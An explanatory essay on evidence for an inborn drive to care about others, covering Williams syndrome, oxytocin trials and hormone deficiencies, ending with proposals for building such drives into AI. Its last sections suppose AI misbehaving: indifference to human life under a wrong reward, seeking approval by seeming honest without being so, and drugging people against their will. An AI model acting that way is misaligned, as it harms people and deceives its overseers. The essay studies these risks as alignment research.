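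Other genes contribute too. Mice missing one copy of both *Gtf2i* and its neighbour *Gtf2ird1* don't show the full effects of losing the whole stretch. Experiments also disagree on whether mice with the whole deletion are more sociable. *A Del(5Ncf1-Fkbp6) mouse model of Williams syndrome* (2025) reports a stronger preference for company and signs of low fear in a new line with a large deletion. But Nygaard, Swift and colleagues mention in *Oxytocin receptor activation does not mediate associative fear deficits* (2021) that their laboratory saw no change in a standard test of social approach.

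Ordinary variation in the gene may affect social traits in healthy people. Crespi and Hurd (2014), in *Cognitive-behavioral phenotypes of Williams syndrome are associated with genetic variation*, studied two common variants in 488 students. In their main analysis, neither low social anxiety nor poor communication was significantly linked to the variants by itself. The link was clear only when they combined the two traits into a single score intended to resemble the syndrome. They hadn't checked this score on people with Williams syndrome, and they didn't measure generosity.

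### Sociable mice that comfort no more than others

Researchers can also use the mice to test concern more directly. Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Unaltered empathy-related behaviors in Williams–Beuren syndrome mouse models*, used the two lines that are each missing about half of the DNA that people with Williams syndrome lack. In one test, a mouse watched another receive electric shocks. Mice often freeze at this sight even when nothing has happened to them, which researchers treat as a simple form of shared feeling. Twelve mice from each line froze about as much as their normal siblings.

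In another test, a mouse met a partner that had just been shocked. Mice tend to groom a distressed partner and stay in contact with it. Ten mice from the line missing *Gtf2i*, which earlier experiments had found to be unusually sociable, did this no more than normal mice. Neither did thirteen mice from the other line.

So and colleagues suggest that people with Williams syndrome may seem more empathetic because they are less inhibited around others, and that their capacity for empathy is much the same as anyone else's. The mouse results give this some support, but with ten mice per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. None of the mice lacked the whole stretch of DNA that is deleted in Williams syndrome, and the genes in it may have an effect only when they are missing together.

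It is also odd that the comforting didn't increase at all, since it consisted largely of touching the partner, and a mouse that just wanted company should have done more of it. Perhaps a distressed partner is less attractive company, or this group's sociability shows up only in some situations. So and colleagues don't report a separate test of how sociable these particular mice were.

### Blood hormones

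Dai, Carter and colleagues (2012), in *Oxytocin and Vasopressin Are Dysregulated in Williams Syndrome*, measured two hormones linked to social behaviour in 13 people with the syndrome and eight without it. Median oxytocin was about three times as high in the Williams group (538 picograms per millilitre, compared with 181). Vasopressin was also slightly higher (78, compared with 61), but not significantly.

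They also compared oxytocin levels with earlier measures of social behaviour in 11 of the people with Williams syndrome. Those with more oxytocin were more willing to approach strangers (a correlation of 0.85) but had poorer everyday social and communication skills (−0.79). If oxytocin does affect their behaviour, it seems to make them more willing to approach people without improving their relationships.

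Hormone levels also varied a great deal among people with the syndrome. When the researchers played participants their favourite music and later had them put a hand in cold water, the largest hormone responses all came from the same six people with the syndrome. Strong sociability is much more common than that among people with the syndrome, which suggests that it doesn't require high or unstable hormone levels.

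The results in mice don't support a simple link either. Nygaard and colleagues measured oxytocin in the blood of 13 mice with the whole deletion and 11 normal mice, and both groups averaged about 1,138 picograms per millilitre. However, individual levels varied so widely that a single sample from each mouse could have missed a difference, and blood levels are an uncertain guide to oxytocin's activity in the brain. They also blocked oxytocin's effects in the brain to see whether this would restore the mice's weak fear memories. It didn't, and they didn't test whether it made the mice less sociable.

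### More reward, less fear or weaker brakes?

There are three main explanations for the sociability of people with Williams syndrome. They may find other people more rewarding, they may be less afraid of strangers, or they may feel a normal wish to approach strangers but be unable to hold back.

The experiments in which mice worked twice as hard for company and people learned better from smiles support the first explanation. Järvinen and Bellugi's review also supports it, reporting that most people's bodily response to faces weakens as they see more of them, while people with the syndrome keep responding as if each face were new.

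The second explanation relies mostly on the amygdala, which responds less than usual to threatening faces in people with Williams syndrome. *Reward circuitry dysfunction in psychiatric and neurodevelopmental disorders and genetic syndromes* describes a study that linked this reduced response to their tendency to approach strangers. The pupils of people with Williams syndrome also widen less at negative expressions. Reduced fear would explain why they approach untrustworthy faces, but the reduction must be limited to social fear, since they are anxious about so much else. Reduced fear also wouldn't easily explain why smiles help them learn, because the coins weren't frightening.

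The third explanation, which *Preserved search asymmetry in the detection of fearful faces among neutral faces* calls the frontal lobe account, is that the frontal lobes fail to restrain the desire to approach. People with the syndrome do have trouble with planning and self-control, much like people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Scans also show unusual activity in their orbitofrontal cortex, a region on the underside of the frontal lobes that overlaps with the vmPFC. This region responded more to sad faces than to happy ones in healthy people, but about equally to both in people with Williams syndrome.

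Weak self-control can't be the whole explanation. It should have made the mice press more for milk as well as for company, and made people keep more sweets and accept the single sweet when the puppet was getting four. The three explanations are compatible, though, and the missing genes may well contribute to all of them. The evidence for stronger reward is the most direct, because people and mice changed their behavior to get that reward.

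### From liking people to caring about them

Williams syndrome shows that an inborn difference can change how strongly people are drawn to others. That supports the idea of an inborn drive for company, like the one Liu and colleagues found in isolated mice. But *GTF2I* is active in much of the brain and body, so its influence on sociability doesn't mean that the gene, or any circuit it affects, evolved to make people sociable. The syndrome is even weaker evidence for an inborn drive to care about others' welfare.

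In Byrnes's formula for social reward, Williams syndrome might prolong the signal that a person is present and make every stranger count as a friend. Both changes should increase Sympathy Reward as well as the pleasure of company, unless people with the syndrome also register less of others' distress, as their weaker responses to negative expressions might suggest. So the ordinary giving in the first sharing trial doesn't refute his theory, but it doesn't support the idea that the missing genes strengthen the whole circuit.

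The general-learning account has a similar difficulty. If children learn to value other people's happiness because it predicts something good for themselves, children who enjoy company far more than usual should learn to value that happiness more. A man of 22 with the syndrome has found happy people especially rewarding for two decades. If what he learned from this extended to strangers he would never meet, he should have given them more sweets. He may have learned only that people are worth being near, or his intellectual disability and failed friendships may have kept him from learning more. On either account, a strong liking for people doesn't seem to be enough to make someone unusually generous towards a person who isn't there.

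## Is oxytocin the signal of a prosocial drive?

If humans have an inborn drive to care about others, something in the brain must carry its signal, and oxytocin is the best-known candidate. The hormone helps start labour, triggers the release of breast milk and, in many mammals, bonds mothers to their young. In *Genomic conflicts and sexual antagonism in human health*, Mokkonen and Crespi (2015) describe how evolution seems to have reused the same system for bonds between mates and within cooperating groups. Researchers have tested oxytocin's role by giving people more of it and by studying people and animals that lack part of the oxytocin system.

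### A hormone that is hard to measure

Two clusters of cells in the hypothalamus make most of the body's oxytocin. They also make vasopressin, a hormone that controls how much water the kidneys retain. Both are chains of nine amino acids, seven of which are the same. The cells send both hormones to the back of the pituitary, a small gland beneath the brain, which releases them into the blood.

Oxytocin also enters the brain, where it acts on cells that carry its receptor. *Understanding social attachment as a window into the neural basis of prosocial behavior* (2023) reviews work on prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs. They have more of these receptors than less monogamous species do in the anterior cingulate, the front of the insula and part of the striatum, all regions that bvFTD damages in people.

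A blood sample shows how much oxytocin the pituitary has released into the body, which may differ from what is happening in the brain. *Arginine Vasopressin Deficiency and Oxytocin Deficiency in the Endocrine Clinic* (2025) adds that oxytocin enters the blood in pulses and breaks down quickly, and that laboratories have no standard way of measuring it. Healthy people had a median level of 181 picograms per millilitre in the study of Williams syndrome but 77 in a Swiss study, and doctors have no validated test for a shortage.

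A nasal spray probably delivers some oxytocin to the brain along the nerves of the nose and face, but how much is uncertain. *Adaptive crossover designs for assessment of symptomatic treatments targeting behaviour in neurodegenerative disease* (Finger, Berry and colleagues, 2018) cites a study in which a single dose raised oxytocin in the fluid around volunteers' brains and spinal cords by 64% after 75 minutes. The paper still lists this uncertainty as a challenge for trials.

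Researchers don't agree on the dose either. Most experiments use 24 international units (IU, a measure of a hormone's strength). *Oxytocin substitution therapy in patients with AVP deficiency* (Atila, Leibnitz and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this dose has the largest effect on the brain and that higher doses have less effect. But a study of frontotemporal dementia settled on 72 IU.

A drive reinforces helping by producing a reward at the right moment, such as when a friend smiles. A spray raises oxytocin whatever the person is doing, so even a perfect one would get the timing wrong. Suppose helping brings a reward of 0.5 and resting brings 0.2. If the spray added 0.3 to both, helping would still be better by 0.3. So a spray might not make anyone kinder even if oxytocin is the brain's own reward for kindness.

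### The experiment that made oxytocin famous

For *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues (2005) recruited 194 male students in Zurich, most of whom played a trust game. Fifty minutes before the game, the players sprayed either 24 IU of oxytocin or a placebo into their noses. Each investor had 12 units of money and could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them to an anonymous trustee, who received three times that amount.

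The 29 investors who took oxytocin sent an average of 9.6 units, compared with 8.1 for the 29 who took the placebo. Thirteen in the oxytocin group sent the maximum, compared with six in the placebo group. In a separate experiment, a random mechanism with the same odds replaced the trustees. Investors in that experiment sent an average of 7.5 units, whether or not they had taken oxytocin. Kosfeld and colleagues concluded that oxytocin makes people more willing to take risks with other people, but not risks in general.

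An investor may send money in the hope of getting more back, so trust isn't the same as prosocial motivation. The trustees' decisions were a better test of that motivation, because anything they returned was a loss to them and they would never play the same investor again. Trustees who took oxytocin returned no more than those who took the placebo, so even in this experiment there was no sign that oxytocin made people more willing to give something up.

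The patients with vmPFC damage in Moretto and colleagues' trust game also sent more than other people did, but they didn't return more. In both cases, the researchers suspect that the players worried less about betrayal.

The statistical evidence was also weak. The p-value of 0.029 for the difference between investors came from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test, which the researchers used for most of their other comparisons, would double it to about 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

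The claim about social risk is weaker still. It would be supported if oxytocin had a significantly larger effect in the trust game than in the game of chance, but the published averages and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.2 for that comparison. The researchers instead compared investors on oxytocin across the two games, which mixes the effect of the hormone with any difference between the games.

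### How small studies produced a large effect

Suppose oxytocin made investors send 0.6 units more on average, and individual transfers had a standard deviation of 3 units, roughly as they did in Zurich. With 29 people in each group, the difference between the groups would have to be at least about 1.6 units to be significant in a two-sided test. Only about one study in nine would produce a difference that large.

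If 20 laboratories ran this experiment, about two would get a significant result, and both would report an effect at least two and a half times too big. If journals published only those two, readers would see what looked like a large effect and a successful replication.

Measuring many outcomes makes false positives more likely. If a treatment does nothing, a trial with ten independent outcomes still has a 40% chance of finding at least one significant effect. *Social Interaction Improved by Oxytocin in the Subclass of Autism with Comorbid Intellectual Disabilities* (2019) lists nine trials of repeated oxytocin doses in autistic people, with between 9 and 53 people in each group. Five found no improvement in any main outcome, but three of those five reported an improvement in another outcome, so seven of the nine trials reported at least one improvement.

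### What larger studies of trust found

Ernst Fehr, one of the researchers behind the Zurich experiment, later helped test its finding again in a study of 677 men in Germany and Belgium (Declerck, Boone and colleagues, 2020, *Oxytocin and Trust*). The researchers registered their hypothesis in advance, and the study had more than a 95% chance of detecting an effect of the size they expected.

In one version, groups of eight men sat round a table before playing, much as the students in Zurich had. In the other, the players never met. The researchers expected oxytocin to make friendly signals more noticeable, and so to increase trust most among men who had met.

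Oxytocin had no effect on trust among the men who had met. Questionnaires suggested that sitting together had, if anything, made them feel less connected to one another. Among the men who hadn't met, oxytocin did seem to make those who had scored low on a trust questionnaire two weeks earlier more trusting. The researchers hadn't predicted this and warned readers to treat it with caution.

The researchers then tested this properly with 359 men with low trust scores, who played the anonymous version. The University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* (2026) reports that those who took oxytocin sent about 15% more than those who took the placebo. An earlier version of the study, *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust* (Vogt, Bengart and colleagues, 2025), combined these men with 219 from the previous experiment and found an increase of 16.9%.

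The 15% is the better estimate, because the researchers got the hypothesis from the earlier men's results. The combined figure implies an increase of about 20% among those earlier men, so the effect seems to have shrunk when the researchers tested new people.

This is good evidence that oxytocin can change some men's behaviour towards strangers, but it doesn't confirm the 2005 finding. The original effect appeared in ordinary students who had briefly sat with other players, whereas the new one appeared in distrustful men who had met none of the other players. Fehr, who also worked on the new study, suggests oxytocin may make these men expect more cooperation or fear being cheated less. Neither would mean they cared more about the trustee. Nobody knows yet whether the result applies to women.

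Donating is a much closer measure of prosocial motivation than investing is. *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a dose increased donations among men who had experienced more adversity as children. If oxytocin makes some men more generous and others less, it isn't a simple signal to help. The finding also depends on dividing people into subgroups, so it needs a new test, as the low-trust result has now had.

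### Kindness to one's own side

Some researchers think oxytocin's effect depends on who the other person is. The review of social attachment describes a prominent theory that the hormone encourages cooperation within a group and hostility towards outsiders. It cites several experiments in which a dose of oxytocin increased people's bias towards their own group, and work suggesting that the hormone may contribute to conflict between groups. Similarly, animals that have bonded with a mate often attack strangers.

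This pattern wouldn't count against a role for oxytocin in Byrnes's proposed drive. In his formula, another person's pleasure is rewarding if that person is a friend and unpleasant if they are an enemy. If oxytocin strengthened the whole response by a fifth, the reward for a friend's happiness and the penalty for an enemy's would both rise from 10 to 12, making people kinder to friends and more spiteful toward enemies.

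The general-learning account can also explain the pattern, because people learn who belongs to their group and how its members have treated them. The bias towards one's own group, unlike the low-trust effect, comes from a period that Vogt and colleagues associate with small samples, hypotheses invented after the results and failed replications. Neither account has to explain the bias unless a large preregistered study confirms it.

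### Trials in autism

Autism was an obvious condition to treat with oxytocin because autistic people often find social interaction difficult. The largest trial, reported in *Intranasal Oxytocin in Children and Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Sikich, Kolevzon and colleagues, 2021), enrolled 290 people aged 3 to 17 and lasted 24 weeks. The other trials in a 2023 review, *Intranasal Oxytocin in Pediatric Populations*, had between 18 and 87 participants.

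Parents and other carers rated behaviour such as social withdrawal. Scores improved by 3.7 points with oxytocin and 3.5 with the placebo, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's summary of the trial. A gap at least this large would often arise by chance (p = 0.61). Few people dropped out. NICHD, the US child health institute, reports that 139 people finished the course of oxytocin and 138 finished the placebo.

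Children given the placebo also improved. Without that comparison, nearly all the children's apparent progress would have looked like an effect of oxytocin.

*The effect of oxytocin nasal spray on social interaction in young children with autism* (2022) tested 87 children for 12 weeks and found no effect overall. Carers reported some improvement in children aged three to five, but clinicians' ratings and the other measures showed no benefit in that age group. Younger children may respond differently, but the carers' result may also be another chance finding among several outcomes.

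These trials are poor tests of concern for others, because autistic people don't generally lack it. They share about as much as other people of similar IQ, as Foti and colleagues pointed out. The trials tested whether oxytocin makes social life easier for autistic people, and in the best ones it didn't.

### Can oxytocin restore interest in other people?

Frontotemporal dementia is a more relevant condition, because patients lose concern for others that they once had. Two early trials of oxytocin, with 20 and 23 patients, found no clear effect on apathy, according to *A Systematic Review of Pharmacological Interventions for Apathy in Aging Neurocognitive Disorders*. Finger and colleagues thought the brain might stop responding to frequent doses, as happens in some animals, so they designed a larger trial, FOXY, to compare dosing schedules.

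Each patient took an oxytocin spray for six weeks and a placebo spray for another six, in random order, with a six-week break between them. On treatment days, carers gave two doses of 72 IU. The first 60 patients took the spray every day, every second day or every third day. The researchers then chose the most promising schedule and tested it on 34 more patients.

EMJ's *Intranasal Oxytocin Shows Promise for Apathy in Frontotemporal Dementia* (2025) reports that when patients took oxytocin every third day, their apathy scores were 1.32 points lower than with the placebo (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 2.43). This schedule had the best result of the three tested, though the analysis gave it only a 48% chance of being the best.

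Before the trial, Finger and colleagues set two points as the smallest improvement that would matter to patients. The average effect was smaller than that, although the interval doesn't rule out an effect of two points. The true effect may also be smaller than the estimate. The researchers chose the schedule that had looked best in the first stage and then included that stage in the final analysis, so any luck that made the schedule look best would also have raised the estimate.

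Fazio (2025), in *Study shows promise for treating core symptom of frontotemporal dementia*, reports that carers noticed one patient begin to phone family members and another make coffee for a spouse without being asked. The second could be read as a return of concern, because making coffee for someone is a small sacrifice.

But apathy is broader than loss of concern. The scale also covers lost interest in hobbies and chores, so a patient's score could improve because they had more energy for everything, even if they cared no more about others. Dopamine medication makes people with Parkinson's disease work harder for others, but nobody takes this as evidence that dopamine is the signal of a drive to care. In FOXY, empathic concern was planned only as a secondary outcome.

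Carers' ratings can also be unreliable. Finger and colleagues note that in autism research, carers' reports of improvement were strongly related to whether they believed the patient was getting the real drug. The team therefore planned to film patients at meals and have their behaviour rated by people who didn't know which treatment each patient was getting. Those ratings would be better evidence of a change in how patients treat other people.

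### Why the hypothalamus is a better test than the cortex

To find out whether concern depends on oxytocin, researchers need to study people who have lost it, because giving extra oxytocin to healthy people can't show this. These people are especially relevant to the dedicated-drive account because their damage is in the hypothalamus, where Byrnes places much of the machinery for inborn drives.

Damage to the vmPFC probably affects learned values, so both accounts predict that helping may stop. Their predictions differ for damage to the hypothalamus, which could remove a drive and leave the cortex able to learn. Concern should then fade if it depends on the drive, but last if it depends on kindness being rewarded.

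The best-studied patients have vasopressin deficiency, formerly called central diabetes insipidus, which affects about one person in 25,000. Tumours, inflammation or head injuries damage the cells that make vasopressin or the fibres that carry it to the pituitary, so the kidneys lose too much water and the patient is constantly thirsty. A synthetic substitute for vasopressin controls the thirst, but many patients remain anxious or low, or find it hard to describe their feelings. Because neighbouring cells make oxytocin, doctors suspected that these patients might also lack oxytocin.

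### A test with ecstasy

Ordinary blood tests couldn't settle the question, so Atila, Holze and colleagues (2023) used MDMA (ecstasy) in *Oxytocin in response to MDMA provocation test in patients with arginine vasopressin deficiency*. The drug normally causes a surge of oxytocin and feelings of trust and closeness. Fifteen patients and 15 healthy people of similar age, sex and build took 100 milligrams of MDMA on one day and a placebo on another.

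At the start, the two groups had similar oxytocin levels, with medians of 60 picograms per millilitre in the patients and 77 in the healthy people. After MDMA, the median rise was 659 in the healthy people but only 66 in the patients.

The healthy people felt the drug's usual warmth, empathy and relief from anxiety, while the patients felt very little of these. But eight people in each group reported fatigue, and eight in each had a dry mouth. The patients therefore seem to have had many of the drug's physical effects but not its social ones.

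MDMA acts on several signalling systems, particularly serotonin, and an injury to the hypothalamus could disrupt more than one of them, so neither kind of evidence shows that oxytocin produces the warm feelings. Oxytocin also doesn't seem to be enough by itself, since investors who took it in the 2005 trust experiment reported no change in mood or calmness. Either the spray delivers too little oxytocin to the brain, or MDMA's effects need something else as well.

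The patients' everyday lives are more informative about concern for others. Their typical complaints are anxiety, low mood and trouble putting feelings into words, which are very different from the coldness that families describe in bvFTD. If oxytocin were the reward that keeps concern going, people who lost it as adults would gradually stop caring about others, and their families should notice.

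This argument has two weaknesses. First, Atila, Holze and colleagues excluded anyone with a serious psychiatric disorder, so they may have missed the worst-affected patients. Second, damage near the pituitary could stop oxytocin from entering the blood without cutting the fibres that carry it into the brain. The patients' weak response to MDMA suggests that their brains lacked oxytocin too, but this evidence is indirect.

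### Other people who lack oxytocin

Researchers have looked for a safer way than MDMA to test for oxytocin deficiency. *Plasma oxytocin levels in response to glucagon in patients with arginine vasopressin deficiency* (2024) tested glucagon, a hormone that raises blood sugar, in ten patients and ten healthy people. Oxytocin hardly rose even in the healthy people, from a median of 83 to 93, so glucagon can't reveal a deficiency. *Oxytocin: a neglected hormone in pituitary disease* (2025) reports better results with insulin, which roughly doubled oxytocin in healthy people but didn't raise it in patients with vasopressin deficiency.

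The same review covers people with craniopharyngioma, a tumour that grows beside the hypothalamus and pituitary. Exercise raises oxytocin in healthy people's saliva by 50% or more, but it didn't in these patients. They also scored lower on empathy and emotion recognition, and higher on depression, anxiety and autistic traits. *Hypopituitarism is associated with lower oxytocin concentrations and reduced empathic ability* (2017) found a similar combination in people whose pituitary glands produce too little of several hormones.

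These are the closest findings to what the dedicated-drive account predicts, but they are hard to interpret. A tumour in this region, or the surgery to remove it, can disrupt eyesight, sleep, appetite and several hormones at once. People who are depressed or can't see faces well may do badly on an empathy test for those reasons. Studies that measured oxytocin once in patients with hypothalamic or pituitary disease also conflict. Some found less than usual, some the same amount and some more.

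Atila, Leibnitz and colleagues point out that the psychological problems also occur in people who lack vasopressin but whose other pituitary hormones are normal. A lack of those other hormones therefore can't be the whole explanation. But even if oxytocin is linked to empathy scores, the link would mostly concern reading and sharing feelings. The patients didn't have to give anything up for another person in any of these tests.

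In Prader–Willi syndrome, a genetic condition, the oxytocin shortage begins before birth. People with the syndrome have fewer oxytocin cells in the hypothalamus, and as babies they suck weakly and cry little for their mothers. According to Mokkonen and Crespi, mice that lack *Magel2*, one of the genes involved, also suckle poorly, and a single injection of oxytocin after birth corrects this.

This is good evidence that oxytocin helps a baby seek care, which is different from giving care, though the two may be connected. Mokkonen and Crespi also describe female mice that lack another gene, *Peg3*. As adults, these mice have far fewer oxytocin cells and nurse their pups less. The missing gene may affect their mothering in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show that oxytocin is responsible.

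### Voles that bond without the receptor

Animal experiments can block oxytocin's effects much more selectively than a tumour does. The review of social attachment describes two experiments in which drugs that block the oxytocin receptor reduced behaviour close to concern. Prairie voles normally groom a cagemate that has been through a stressful experience, even if they didn't see it happen. Blocking the receptor in their anterior cingulate stopped this. In marmosets, which are small monkeys, blocking the receptor stopped partners from sharing food.

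Sharing food is a sacrifice, so the marmoset result is some of the best evidence that oxytocin contributes to prosocial motivation. But the monkeys may have stopped sharing because the drug made them less interested in their partners' company and they spent less time together.

Earlier experiments with drugs that block the oxytocin receptor had convinced many researchers that voles need the receptor to form pair bonds. In 2023, Berendzen and colleagues tested this by breeding prairie voles without a working oxytocin receptor. The voles still preferred their mates to strangers. Mothers gave birth to healthy pups, and parents cared for them until they were weaned.

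One explanation is that a brain that develops without the receptor forms bonds in another way, perhaps by relying more on vasopressin, while an adult brain given a drug has no time to adapt. Another explanation is that the drugs used in earlier experiments also affected something besides the oxytocin receptor, which is plausible given how similar oxytocin and vasopressin are. Either way, a vole doesn't need the receptor to become attached to a mate or to look after its young.

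A vole that bonds normally without the oxytocin receptor might still ignore a distressed cagemate. Repeating the consolation test with these voles would show whether the receptor matters more for responding to another animal's distress than for wanting its company.

### Reward, spotlight or replaceable part?

Oxytocin might be the drive's reward signal, meaning its release makes another person's good fortune feel good. The voles and marmosets whose oxytocin was blocked fit this idea, as do the patients who felt so little on MDMA. But oxytocin spray didn't make trustees more generous, and people with Williams syndrome gave an ordinary number of sweets despite signs of unusually high oxytocin. The patients with vasopressin deficiency are a more serious problem for the idea, because they have had plenty of opportunity to unlearn their concern for others and no one has reported that they did.

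A popular alternative is that oxytocin makes social cues more noticeable, and so affects what people learn from them. In the update rule, this could mean a higher learning rate for social events. Suppose someone values a neighbour's company at 2, and oxytocin doubles the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.2. If the neighbour is delightful (a reward of 10), the value rises to 3.6 instead of 2.8. If the neighbour is cruel (a reward of −10), it falls to −0.4 instead of 0.8. The same dose would therefore make people warmer or colder towards others, depending on how they are treated.

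This would explain why oxytocin's effects seem to vary so much with the person and the situation. It also fits either account of concern, since both rely on learning from other people. But it can explain almost any result afterwards. Declerck and colleagues designed their study around this idea and predicted more trust among men who had met. When that didn't happen, they suggested that the meeting had produced negative cues instead. They may be right, but researchers can test the idea only if they measure how friendly a situation feels before they look at oxytocin's effect there.

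The voles without oxytocin receptors support a third possibility, that oxytocin is one of several signals that help social circuits work, and the others can do much of what it does. A shortage might then cause anxiety or make other people's feelings harder to read without removing concern. This also seems the most likely explanation of the human evidence, but that evidence comes from only a few dozen patients, and nobody has tested their willingness to make a sacrifice.

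A current trial could improve on this. Atila, Leibnitz and colleagues are giving adults with vasopressin deficiency either oxytocin or a placebo twice a day for 28 days. The main outcomes are anxiety and emotion recognition, but the researchers will also measure empathy and may ask someone close to each patient about changes in the patient's social and emotional behaviour. If they added Lockwood and colleagues' handle-squeezing task, they could see whether oxytocin makes patients work harder for a stranger but not for themselves.

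Even a clear negative result would not rule out a dedicated prosocial drive. Such a drive need not depend on a single hormone, just as hunger doesn't. Byrnes's theory requires inborn circuits that respond to other people's feelings, whatever chemicals those circuits use. To test it, researchers would need to study people who had lost those circuits, but the patients studied so far were chosen because they had lost a hormone.

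## If concern for others needs its own drive, could one be built into an AI?

Some AI programs learn from reward much as the update rule describes, except that a programmer decides what counts as a reward. That choice takes very little code but greatly affects what the program learns. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of AlphaZero, which learns board games from a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. If someone swapped the two numbers, the same program would become very good at losing. If a similar program, MuZero, always received a reward of 0, its moves would stay random forever. It "won't start fighting for justice", Byrnes writes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*.

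On the dedicated-drive account, if nothing in an AI's reward responds to people's welfare, we shouldn't expect the AI to develop concern for people, or to keep any that appears by accident, since learned values fade when they go unrewarded. The AI might go on helping people as long as this earned it something else, such as praise or computing power, but not once it could get those things without them. Byrnes expects an AI with the wrong reward to be callously indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies.

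Byrnes doesn't think a good upbringing would prevent this. Programmers can choose an AI's "childhood", but an AI that keeps learning will eventually settle into whatever its reward and the real world favour. He compares it to grown-up children who move to a distant city and drop the habits their parents taught them.

Understanding people well wouldn't be enough either. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made this point about an earlier essay, *Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory* (Berg, 2021). An AI that predicts people well will learn to work out what they think and feel, because its predictions depend on it. But it can do this without sharing their feelings, so researchers would need to learn from the brain how that sharing works.

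These arguments concern a future "brain-like" AI that would learn from reward throughout its life. Many researchers expect language models to become generally intelligent without working this way. If they are right, Byrnes's theory has little relevance to AI safety, according to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*.

### Copying what makes people trustworthy

In *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* (2022), Cameron Berg, who studied cognitive science before turning to AI safety, proposed copying the source of human concern for others in AI. He notes that many plans for safe AI rely on human judgement. In one, two AIs debate and a person decides which has won, and few people would want that person to be a psychopath. Berg concludes that these plans depend on something in most people's brains that makes them look after the interests of others.

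Under his own plan, researchers would use mathematical models of social behaviour to identify the brain's most important prosocial algorithms, and then find ways to run versions of them in an AI. If this worked well enough, the AI might not need a human judge.

The handle-squeezing study, which came after Berg wrote, illustrates how hard the first step is. Lockwood and colleagues' equation, V = R − K × E², describes how much effort people will make for a stranger. A programmer could easily give an AI the same K for strangers as for itself. But the equation starts from R, the stranger's reward, which participants read off a screen. An AI in the real world would have to work out what is good for someone, and its own reward would have to depend on the answer.

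### Three ingredients

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes wants to give an AI versions of Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, and thinks this would take three ingredients.

The AI first needs ideas of human emotions that its reward code can locate. This is the symbol grounding problem again, since nobody can know in advance where a program will store its idea of sadness. One solution is to copy the brain, by giving the AI emotions of its own and letting it learn to recognise them. Another is to train it on many videos of people, then search the trained program for its ideas of emotions and label them. Programmers might also try to write the ideas in by hand, but Byrnes suspects that this makes no sense. The AI would still have to learn how sadness connects to everything else it knows, which is the hard part.

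He leans towards searching and labelling, although he is sceptical of relying on such methods in general. A brain-like AI might have millions of ideas to examine, and it would keep changing. A developer who kept pausing it to inspect it could also lose to a less careful rival. The number of ideas should matter less here, because programmers would need to find only those about emotions.

The AI must also use these ideas when it thinks about people. Byrnes would copy the brain here by giving the AI detectors for faces and voices that direct its attention to a person, and probably a small reward for paying attention to people at all. Ordinary machine learning can already provide the detectors.

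Finally, the ideas must trigger rewards. Watching videos could give the AI Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, because the people in them aren't reacting to the AI. To get Approval Reward, it would need to talk to real people who were pleased or displeased with it. Programmers could choose whose approval counted, unlike parents, who can't choose which friends their teenagers admire.

Asterisk describes how a young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it, while its dopamine cells signal whether each note is closer to the memory or further from it. This shows that a brain can base rewards on something it has learned. But matching a note is much simpler than recognising that a friend is unhappy.

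### Choosing whom to please, or what to be proud of

Byrnes hopes Approval Reward would lead to something like pride in an AI, rather than mere praise-seeking. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he suggests that people seek the faint reward of imagined approval perhaps 10,000 times a day. This can keep them honest when nobody is watching, if they take pride in honesty.

He describes two ways someone might come to be proud of a trait, using the example of Bob, who becomes a wine connoisseur. On the *person-first* route, Bob's friends admire knowledge of wine, so he learns about it to be like them. On the *desire-first* route, Bob starts out loving wine, so he comes to admire other people who know about it and then takes pride in being one of them.

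The person-first route seems easier to control, because programmers could make the AI admire someone honest, whom Byrnes calls Hugh. But the AI will learn to seek Hugh's approval rather than honesty, because every reward comes when he expresses approval, and he will sometimes approve of things that aren't honest. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh reacts at once to how the AI comes across.

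Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first route. He would make the AI dislike being confused and enjoy understanding things, hoping it would come to admire clear, truthful people and take pride in being truthful itself. He thinks this is how he became scrupulous about honesty. The AI's job would be to work out how the world could protect itself from dangerous AI, and to tell people what it found even if they didn't want to hear it. He says of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but it is still his favourite because the alternatives seem worse to him.

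The evidence for this route is thin. It is mostly Byrnes's observations of himself and of colleagues with similar temperaments, and he isn't sure how the last step, from loving something to being proud of it, works in the brain. Truthfulness also doesn't guarantee concern for others. A scientist can be scrupulously honest but unwilling to give up time to help anyone, so the AI would still need Sympathy Reward or something like it.

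Byrnes does suggest a desire-first route to compassion, in which people learn that compassionate friends are useful, come to admire compassion, and then take pride in their own. But this route starts from needing other people's help, so an AI that didn't need anyone's compassion might never learn that compassionate friends are useful.

### Too much sympathy

An AI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel as much pleasure and as little displeasure as possible. Byrnes thinks a very powerful one might strap everybody to tables and keep them on heroin. Humans are tempted in the same way, but less strongly. *Social drives 1* gives the examples of slipping antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink and, historically, lobotomies. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward usually stops people from acting this way because it makes them want to respect others' wishes and follow social norms.

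He argues that some balance between the two rewards must work, because a strong enough Sympathy Reward overrides everything else and a weak enough one does nothing. Somewhere in between, it should matter without taking over, but he doesn't know where.

The safe range may also move, as the following made-up figures show. An AI can leave a man to live as he likes, which gives him 5 units of pleasure and earns the AI 2 units of approval. Or it can drug him against his will, which gives him 10 units of pleasure and costs the AI 4 units of approval. If w is the weight the AI places on his pleasure, it will drug him when

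10w − 4 > 5w + 2

which means when w is above 1.2. A weight of 1 therefore seems safe. But if the AI later invents a drug that gives 100 units of pleasure, it will use the drug at any weight above about 0.06, unless disapproval grows as well. The man might even be delighted with the AI afterwards, which would turn the loss of approval into a gain.

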